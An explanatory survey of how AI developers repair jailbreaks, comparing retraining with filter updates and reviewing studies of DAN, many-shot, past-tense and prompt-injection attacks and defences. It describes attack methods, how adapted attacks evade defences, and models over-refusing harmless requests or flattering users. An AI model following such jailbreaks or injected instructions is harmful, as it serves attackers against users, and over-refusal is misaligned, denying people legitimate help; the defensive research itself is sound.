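# How jailbreaks of deployed language models are fixed: retraining the model or updating its filters

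## Where a fix can be made, and what it costs

A large language model generates text by running a user's words through billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models as chatbots and train them to refuse some requests, like those for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work for only one or a few forbidden requests, but a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them.

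A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the persistence of jailbreaks to this way of learning. Better data helps the model tell the two kinds of request apart, but no model generalises perfectly, so attackers always have a chance of finding an input that it wrongly answers.

Developers have two main ways to repair a model that is already in use. Retraining changes the weights of the main model, which writes the answers. A filter update changes a separate system, usually a smaller model, that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and can block either. Developers can also do both at once.

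### One request through a hosted chatbot

A hosted chatbot's model stays on the developer's computers, and the user only sends and receives text. Suppose a user sends a request containing a jailbreak.

An input filter may check the request first. This is normally a classifier, a model that rates a text as harmful or harmless, often with a score, instead of replying to it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running side by side, each looking for a particular kind of harm. Some are ordinary Claude models given written instructions to look for violations. Others are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a chosen set of examples. A developer can fix an instructed classifier by rewriting its instructions and a fine-tuned one by training it again. When a filter flags a request, the system can refuse it or send it to a less capable model as a fallback.

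A developer can also change the system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the user's message. This is the quickest fix because it only requires editing text. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. That was not a jailbreak, but it shows how quickly a company can edit a prompt compared with restoring an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday when it recognised the problem, began restoring the previous model on Monday, and needed about 24 hours to finish. Anthropic can also add instructions in the middle of a conversation when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. However, a system prompt works only as far as the model follows it, and many jailbreaks get the model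 to disregard its instructions.

The main model then reads everything and either answers or refuses. A fix at this point means retraining the model. Refusals can vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that OpenAI can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

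An output filter can check the answer before it reaches the user, or while the model is still writing it. Some developers also attach classifiers to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions such classifiers among the improvements the company made for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. A developer can update any of these without changing the main model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its strongest protections run independently of the model, so they stay on even if a user persuades the model not to refuse.

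Some checks happen after the answer has gone out. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose an operation whose separate requests all look innocent. It can then warn the user or close the account. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can act too, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that they add extra filters and warn, slow down or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules. None of this prevents the first misuse, and closing an account stops one user while the technique goes on working for everybody else. But monitoring can turn up attacks that the existing filters missed, and those attacks are the raw material for both kinds of repair. (For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts all these measures into classifiers, access controls, safety training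 and offline monitoring.)

### How training teaches a model to refuse

The standard method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, many with example answers written by hired labellers.

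1. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. People compare the answers and mark which they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
4. The main model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the main model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

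The scores have a definite meaning. In the version that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built at Anthropic, the reward model's scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for two answers give the predicted probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that about 73% of people should prefer A, and a lead of two points about 88%. During step 4 the main model earns this score minus a small penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

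$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{current model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's next-word probabilities have changed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Bai and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

This procedure produces refusals only if the preferences favor them. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests and left refusals for later work. Bai and colleagues taught refusals directly. They paid workers to provoke the model into harmful answers and to pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The reward model learned to score the less harmful reply higher, and the main model learned to produce less harmful replies.

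Early versions of the model learned this too well and gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a flat refusal earns a very good score on a harmful prompt and is easier to learn than being helpful, because the model only has to recognise the type of request. Their data also contained many examples of what the model should avoid and few of good replies to harmful requests. They partly repaired the problem by increasing the share of ordinary, helpful tasks in the training.

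A reward model's scores also become less reliable as the main model changes, because the reward model's training data come from an older version of the main model. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and repeat the whole cycle, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

### What a larger dataset adds

When a developer responds to a jailbreak with "more RLHF", the new data should pair many variations of the attack with refusals, and harmless requests that resemble the attack with helpful answers. For example, if the attack is a role-playing prompt that asks for a bomb recipe, the data should also include role-playing prompts that ask for something harmless, such as a bedtime story.

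*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, the largest public collection built on this plan that year. It has 262,000 prompts with responses, covering direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless counterparts to each. Models trained on more of it became gradually safer without losing general ability. Training on only direct or only disguised requests gave some protection against the other kind, but the mixture worked best. Because the improvement was gradual, this approach may not suit a developer who needs to close one hole within a week.

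In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of leaving out the look-alikes. They had a small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, answer 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times each. They kept the 2,388 prompts on which the model sometimes, but not always, gave harmful help. They then fine-tuned the model on the harder half of these, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. In a second run, they alternated the same attacks with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, paired with helpful answers.

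| Test on the 8-billion-weight model | Before | Attacks only | Attacks and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Attack success rate, WildGuardMix | 3.2% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Refusals of harmless look-alikes, WildJailbreak | 22.4% | 83.8% | 49.0% |
| Refusals of plain harmless requests, WildGuardMix | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% |

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help. Training on attacks alone reduced it to almost zero but made the model refuse almost a third of ordinary requests. Adding look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, reduced the unnecessary refusals but lost some of the protection. The model still refused look-alikes about twice as often as the original did. On WildGuardMix, a separate collection of attacks, the model trained on the mixture barely improved on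 the original, although a smaller Llama model's attack success rate fell from 6.5% to 1.8%. These are small models trained by plain fine-tuning without a reward model, so the percentages will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Bai and colleagues found a trade-off in the same direction with RLHF four years earlier.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that when a model is trained to refuse harmful prompts, it also learns to associate refusal with their harmless features, such as a fictional setting or a certain turn of phrase. Adding generic harmless text to the training data helps only somewhat, because the model can still refuse harmless requests that are close in meaning to the harmful ones. Useful harmless examples therefore have to resemble the prompts used in a particular attack, and somebody has to write or generate them for each new technique.

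### The two repairs as procedures

| Stage | Retraining the main model | Updating a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Attacks with refusals, look-alikes with helpful answers | Attacks marked "block", look-alikes marked "allow" |
| Train | The main model, by RLHF or other fine-tuning | A small classifier |
| Adjust | The weight of safety against other goals | The threshold above which the filter blocks |
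| Test | Safety, general ability, tone, earlier jailbreaks | Attacks caught, harmless requests blocked, earlier jailbreaks |
| Release | A new model for all users | A new filter around the same model |

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode describes the whole retraining route. A candidate model goes through, in order, automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests that can block the release, and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI did all this in April 2025 and still released a model it had to withdraw within days. Among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. None of the release tests measured flattery. A developer who retrains a model to stop a jailbreak runs a similar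 risk and has to test broadly, because the same weights produce all of the model's other behaviour.

Updating a filter changes only what gets blocked, so it requires less testing than retraining the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such update, though it aimed to reduce wrongful blocking rather than stop a jailbreak. Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from forbidden biology, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's own tests, biology requests went to the fallback model about 85% less often. The work took several weeks. Deciding what a filter should block can be slow, even though a small model trains quickly.

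A developer can adjust a filter without retraining it by changing its threshold. If a classifier scores texts from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.8, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 the same day. The filter will then catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a safety margin.

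Most modern filters are language models rather than lists of banned words. They are fine-tuned on examples, which may be generated from written rules, as with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Retraining the deployed model and updating its filters therefore both usually involve training something, but they differ in which model the developer trains and how much else depends on it. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, told Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* that the older reinforcement learning approach needed extensive labelling, whereas small classifiers let Anthropic "deliver really quickly and at scale". That is an outsider's judgement, and he gave no timings.

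### What to count as a cost

Seven costs allow a fair comparison between one fix and another.

- Examples. Someone must collect or generate them, and often label them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Gupta and colleagues needed just under 1,200 attacks for each of their fine-tuning runs on the 8-billion-weight model, and a program did the labelling.
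- Computing for training. The RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second), against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. That is under 2%. The ratio dates from 2022, and may be a poor guide to models that now receive far more reinforcement learning.
- Retesting. After retraining, this covers the whole model. After a filter update, it covers the filter's decisions. In both cases the developer should rerun old jailbreaks, as OpenAI does for Astra, in case the new fix has reopened an old hole.
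- Time until users have protection. The clock starts when the developer learns of the jailbreak and stops when the fix is running for everyone. Training may be a modest part of it: Bai and colleagues retrained both their reward model and their main model roughly every week in 2022, though they released the results to paid testers and not to the public.
- Running cost per request. Retraining adds nothing here, as the new weights take as much computing to run as the old ones. A filter has to process every request, or every answer, for as long as it stays in service. Anthropic puts the volume for its classifiers at trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.
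- False positives. These are harmless requests that the system blocks or refuses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two standard tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. Small rates matter because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, about 99% of what it blocks is harmless.
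- Failures on variants. An out-of-distribution variant is a version of an attack that differs from the examples a defence has trained on. A fix that blocks the reported prompt and misses a rewording of it has bought very little time. Developers find it easy to measure the first and tend to publish that figure, so it pays to check which one a percentage refers to.

The first four costs fall mainly on the developer and recur with each new fix. The developer also pays the running cost, though users may notice it as a delay. False positives affect ordinary users, most of whom have never tried to jailbreak a model.

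### Models with published weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the only copy. Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Meta safety-trained Llama 3 before publishing its weights. If somebody finds a jailbreak for it, Meta can retrain the model and publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and they can keep using them.

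Filters work less well for downloaded models because they are separate from the model, and the person running the copy decides whether to use one. Meta publishes a filter model called Llama Guard, which Gupta and colleagues used as one of three judges of harmful answers, but a user who wants harmful answers will leave it off.

Published weights also let outsiders retrain a model themselves. Gupta and colleagues at the University of Michigan changed how readily Llama 3 refuses by training a small set of additional weights on top of the published ones. Someone else can use the same access to train the model to refuse less, and then they don't need a jailbreak. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can still retrain its own copy or put a filter around it, but either fix protects only that company's service.

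## Early fixes by fine-tuning, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users immediately began looking for ways around its refusals. Getahun (2023) recalls in *Breaking ChatGPT* that users of the earliest versions could simply ask the chatbot to ignore its rules.

The jailbreak that reached the newspapers was a persona called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user asked ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules, and the character answered questions that ChatGPT would normally decline. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a 22-year-old college student who used it to get opinions about Hitler. Anyone could copy the prompt and improve it, and members of a Reddit forum kept doing so. According to Kotaku, it had reached version 6.0 by February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

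OpenAI responded by retraining. According to a magazine account that Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted on his blog that March, the company had already updated ChatGPT several times since November. Its researchers were using adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made against it. One chatbot wrote attacks on another, and the researchers added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI also encouraged the public to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, a spokesperson told Fortune (2023).

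### What outsiders measured in 2023

OpenAI kept older versions of its models available to programmers, so outsiders could ask each version the same questions and compare the replies. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every reply by hand. They asked each question plainly, then again inside a role-play prompt, the one with the most votes on a large jailbreak-sharing website.

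| Direct answers to 100 sensitive questions | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, asked plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak with this prompt in three months, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. GPT-4's drop of 47 points is too large to be chance, but the small changes in GPT-3.5 may be. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion-poll questions, the March version changed its answer to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%.

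GPT-4 changed in other ways over the same three months. It answered 97.6% of the opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its replies to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining why it refused. In one test of a simple formatting instruction, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The share of its code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the code itself had improved. When the researchers removed the extra text around it, 70% passed in June, compared with 52% in March. The reluctance to give opinions seems a plausible side effect of safety training. The formatting problems could have come from anything in the update, and only OpenAI could separate the causes.

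In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 over a longer period and with many more attacks. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Then they ran 55 prompts from the largest families on three dated versions of the model, using questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted.

| GPT-3.5 version | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
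|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the 13 subjects include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model discussed freely. By November, a user who wanted a forbidden answer was more likely on average to get it without a jailbreak than with one. The jailbreak prompts themselves had apparently begun to trigger refusals. When the researchers put a harmless question, such as what one plus one makes, inside the prompts that no longer worked, the model refused that too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard.

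The safeguard depended heavily on exact wording. Random changes to 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their best success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Different automatic rewording methods raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original success rate. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time without changes.

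The version that resisted the shared prompts came eight months after the March version, and one of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. These dates set only an outer limit on how long the fix took, since OpenAI may have started late or had it ready early. Neither team could see what the fix cost.

Filters were not yet a strong alternative. Shen and colleagues added publicly available filters from OpenAI, Together and Nvidia to GPT-3.5, which lowered the average jailbreak's success rate by 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points respectively. OpenAI's filter lowered the success rate of the most effective prompts by 43 points. The researchers suspected that the filters had been trained on too narrow a set of examples. Developers have since built filters from far more capable models, and can update some of these filters from a few observed attacks.

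### Why outsiders could not tell which part had changed

Someone testing ChatGPT from outside sees only its replies, and the same refusal can come from retrained weights, a filter that returns a stock apology, or a new line in the system prompt. OpenAI dated its versions but did not explain what it had changed in each. Chen and colleagues called the updates "opaque" and guessed that GPT-4 had received "a stronger safety layer" in June, which could mean any of these three changes.

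Either a filter or retraining could explain the refusal to add one and one. A filter that recognises known jailbreaks would block everything inside them, including sums, and retraining can have the same effect. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 30 attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had announced in April 2023. The attacks included the popular role-play prompt that Chen and colleagues also used. With that prompt, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 75% of the main test questions in *Jailbroken* and Claude gave none. The paper also reports evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside the role-play prompts.

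Testing reworded attacks does not reveal whether a developer retrained the model or updated its filters, because retrained models and trained filters both learn from examples and can miss a new phrasing. Outsiders can tell which fix was used if the developer publishes the weights, which lets them run the model without the filters, or if the service reports the filters' blocks separately from the model's refusals. For example, outside researchers could count the blocks made by the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024.

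A developer can still point a model name at a new version without telling anyone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which researchers questioned ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The 2023 figures therefore show how well OpenAI's fixes worked, but not what the fixes were. To measure the effect of retraining alone, researchers had to change a model's training and keep everything else the same. Two teams published such experiments in 2024.

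### Training against very long prompts

During 2023, developers expanded the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens, or one long essay, to as many as 10 million in some models. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed that this allowed a new kind of jailbreak. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently.

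The attack's strength grows in a regular way. If $n$ is the number of invented exchanges and $P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, then

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures the model's resistance, averaged over many requests. It is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and zero when the answer is certain. $C$ sets the resistance at the start, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds exchanges. The resistance never drops below $K$. If $K$ is zero, the relation is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The line's intercept, which is its height at one exchange, depends on $C$, and its slope depends on $\alpha$.

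An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. With $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $K = 0$ and 64 exchanges, the resistance is $8/\sqrt{64} = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Suppose one kind of training doubles $C$ to 16, which raises the intercept, and another reduces $\alpha$ to 0.1, which flattens the slope.

| Invented exchanges in the prompt | Before training | Higher intercept | Flatter slope |
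|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 2% |

The higher intercept looks excellent in a test with short prompts, but an attacker overcomes it with a prompt four times as long. The flatter slope doesn't help against the shortest prompt, but it protects against all the long ones.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning both raised the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. They then trained models specifically against the attack. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks containing up to ten exchanges and tested it on attacks containing up to 30. In another, they replaced the usual harmful requests in the reinforcement learning of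 an early version of Claude Instant, a smaller model, with attacks of up to ten exchanges. Both experiments had the same effect as ordinary training, and devoting as much as half of the reinforcement learning prompts to the attack did not help. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary for general readers, says that the training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Anil and colleagues accepted that raising the intercept might be enough for a product with a limited context window, because the number of exchanges an attacker needs grows exponentially with the intercept's height. They doubted that this protection would last, because adding a second jailbreak to the prompt lowers the intercept again, reversing much of the increase.

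Changing the prompt worked better than changing the weights. The team put warnings before and after the user's text, telling the model to beware of jailbreaks. On requests for help with deception, with 205 exchanges in the prompt, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Inserting examples of refusals instead cut it only to 54%. In its summary, Anthropic credits the drop to methods that classify and modify the prompt, but in the paper the team attributes it to the warning text. That makes the fix closer to an edit of the system prompt than to a filter that blocks requests. The team left the effect on harmless requests, including the false-positive rate, for later work. When it published on April 2, 2024, Anthropic said it had already put some protections in place, but did not specify which.

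*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) challenges the finding about the slope, reporting that fine-tuning on examples of the attack paired with suitable refusals did flatten the curve substantially. The researchers combined this with input sanitisation (cleaning up the prompt before the model reads it) and report that the model kept its general performance. Anil and colleagues had written that a different kind of fine-tuning might do better. Their training attacks were also short, and ten exchanges may be too few to teach a model to resist hundreds.

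### Training against reworded requests

The second experiment, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), showed a much simpler weakness. Many models would answer a harmful request if it asked how people had done something in the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times, and counted a success if any attempt produced an unsafe reply. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% of the reworded ones on a single attempt, and 88% within 20 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% and the small Llama 3 from 0% to 27%. With a larger Llama 3 model as the judge and a stricter standard for what counted as harmful, GPT-4o's 88% fell to 65%.

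They then tried to remove the weakness from GPT-3.5 Turbo using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They paired 394 rewordings of 50 of the harmful requests with the same one-line refusal and kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations from a public collection, and they repeated the training with four different proportions. To measure false refusals, they used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, which would be harder to tell apart from harmful requests than most everyday requests are.

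| Share of refusals in the training mix | Success of reworded requests | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a mix with only 5% refusals removed the weakness on requests the model had never seen, but the model then refused about one in five of the borderline harmless requests. Every run used 394 refusals, while the number of ordinary conversation examples ranged from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. Most of the data in a fix like this is therefore there to protect ordinary users from unnecessary refusals.

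Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off. The type of data probably matters too, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* later found. The ordinary conversations that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used did not resemble the attack. Harmless questions about history would have been a more direct counterweight, but they did not include any.

The same weakness appeared in OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Reworded requests succeeded 84% of the time against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview with GPT-4 as the judge, and 50% against both with the larger Llama 3 as the judge. Many of the answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker than those from earlier models. The new input filters blocked 78% of the direct requests but 27% of the reworded ones, so rewording often got past the filters as well as the training. Developers have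 since replaced all of these models, and the percentages may not hold for their successors.

### Wei and colleagues' explanation

A year before these experiments, Wei and colleagues had proposed two reasons why safety training fails, one of which they called competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set the first two aims against the third. DAN did this with a dense set of instructions about how to play the character. To test the idea, they gave GPT-4 32 questions with instructions that made an ordinary refusal hard to write, and it gave harmful answers to 25% of them. When they reversed the instructions, it gave no harmful answers.

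The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from a very large and varied collection of text and then receives safety training on a much smaller one, so it can understand requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. For example, some of the attacks used text in an unusual encoding. GPT-4 could read it and sometimes complied, while GPT-3.5 was safe from that attack because it mostly could not understand the text.

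Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. A more capable model understands more forms of request, so safety training has more to cover. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. Wei and colleagues cited RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model as evidence, but Bai and colleagues had doubted that their own training needed it. The conflict between following instructions and refusing them is harder to remove, because customers want a model that follows instructions.

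The results on reworded requests fit mismatched generalisation well. Models had learned to refuse a question in one tense but answered it in another, and training on a few hundred examples corrected this even for new topics. Adversarial training left the same kind of weakness. Reworded requests succeeded 98% of the time against R2D2, a model trained against one family of computer-generated attacks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 also strongly resisted familiar prompts but was much less resistant to altered ones.

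However, the explanation does not predict where the gaps will be. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another, which seems a bigger change than a different verb tense. They also noticed that summaries of o1's reasoning often mentioned that a reworded request might be harmful, but the model still answered because the question was about history. That looks more like competing objectives, since the model detected the possible harm but gave it too little weight.

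Long prompts are a better example of competing objectives. Anil and colleagues found that learning harmless tasks from examples in a prompt follows the same kind of curve as the attack, so the attack seems to exploit an ability that users value. If the only problem had been a gap in the training data, adding examples of the attack should have closed it, but in their experiments it did not. The flatter slope reported in 2025 weakens this argument because it suggests that the right training examples can separate the harmful use from the helpful one.

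*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the general picture. It tested combinations of attacks that a model could resist one at a time, and reports that the combinations fell outside what the model's safety training had covered. In Wei and colleagues' earlier tests, the strongest combination worked against GPT-4 on 94% of the questions.

### How cheap retraining can be

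The experiment on reworded requests is the strongest argument that retraining is cheap. Two academics with no access to GPT-3.5's weights removed a serious weakness through a commercial service. A program wrote the 394 attacks, and every attack was paired with the same refusal, so nobody had to write individual answers. The fix carried over to harmful requests outside the training set, and it adds no running cost. A developer that is about to train its next model can include the examples in that run at very little extra cost. It can also accept a partial fix, such as the 2% mix, which removed two thirds of the successful attacks and added three false refusals per hundred borderline requests.

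This is what it takes to train the model against one known weakness. The examples were easy to produce because the researchers could already describe the weakness in a sentence. Somebody has to find each new weakness first, and users shared some of their jailbreaks for months before OpenAI's models resisted them. Automated attackers can do part of the searching. OpenAI used paired chatbots for this in early 2023. Google later used automated attackers on Gemini, and OpenAI used them on the ChatGPT Atlas browser.

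Neither experiment had to go through the full retesting that a release requires. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured only attack success and false refusals, which would miss many of the problems an update can cause. For example, software that depended on GPT-4 putting an answer in a fixed format in March 2023 no longer worked in June.

A fix can also block one attack completely and still give little protection. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between patching an exploit, which is one working attack, and patching the vulnerability that makes it possible. Claude v1.3 resisted the popular role-play prompt completely, but for every question in Wei and colleagues' main test set, at least one of 28 attacks worked. The same thing happened across generations of OpenAI's models. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, an older attack that adds computer-generated text to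 a request succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of the time on GPT-4o, but their reworded requests succeeded slightly more often on GPT-4o than on the older model.

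## Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 to 2026: retraining against prompt injection

By 2025, chatbots had begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Google's Gemini could read a user's email and change their calendar, and ChatGPT could operate a web browser. Developers call a model that takes such actions an agent. An agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the agent.

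Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads for its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. For example, an attacker sends a user an email with hidden instructions to forward private documents. When the user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may follow them.

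In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in a prompt injection the user is the victim. A jailbreaker wants content that the developer forbids, while someone injecting a prompt usually wants an action that would be fine if the user had asked for it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions, because they look like legitimate requests. The paper calls these attacks "indirect" prompt injections and classifies jailbreaks as direct ones.

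Google and OpenAI have both described how they retrained a released product against prompt injection, in much more detail than OpenAI gave for its early jailbreak fixes. OpenAI says its retraining is continuous.

### How Google tested Gemini

Shi and colleagues gave Gemini tools to read and send email and to read and edit calendar events. Each test conversation contained an invented private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked for a summary of an email or a meeting invitation that contained the attacker's text. The attack success rate is the share of conversations in which Gemini issued a working command that passed the private detail to the attacker.

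The attacker could not see the conversation, so the same text had to work on hundreds of different conversations. Three automated programs searched for such texts. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, wrote in ordinary language, while Beam Search added strings of random-looking text. The researchers tried 12 combinations of tool, private detail and text format on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller version of Gemini, without defences or the extra safeguards in Google's products. In every combination, at least one program succeeded more than 70% of the time. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

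### Eight defences that leave the weights alone

Next, the researchers added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Four changed the prompt and four tried to detect attacks. The table gives the highest success rate that any of the three programs achieved on the calendar task, where the rate with no defence was 100%. "Existing attacks" are texts developed against the undefended model. For "adapted attacks", the programs searched again with the defence in place.

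| Defence | What it does | Existing attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes prompt injection and shows examples of it | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Inserts special markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
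| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether it is under attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has a separate model check the untrusted text and Gemini's response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has a separate model compare Gemini's response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

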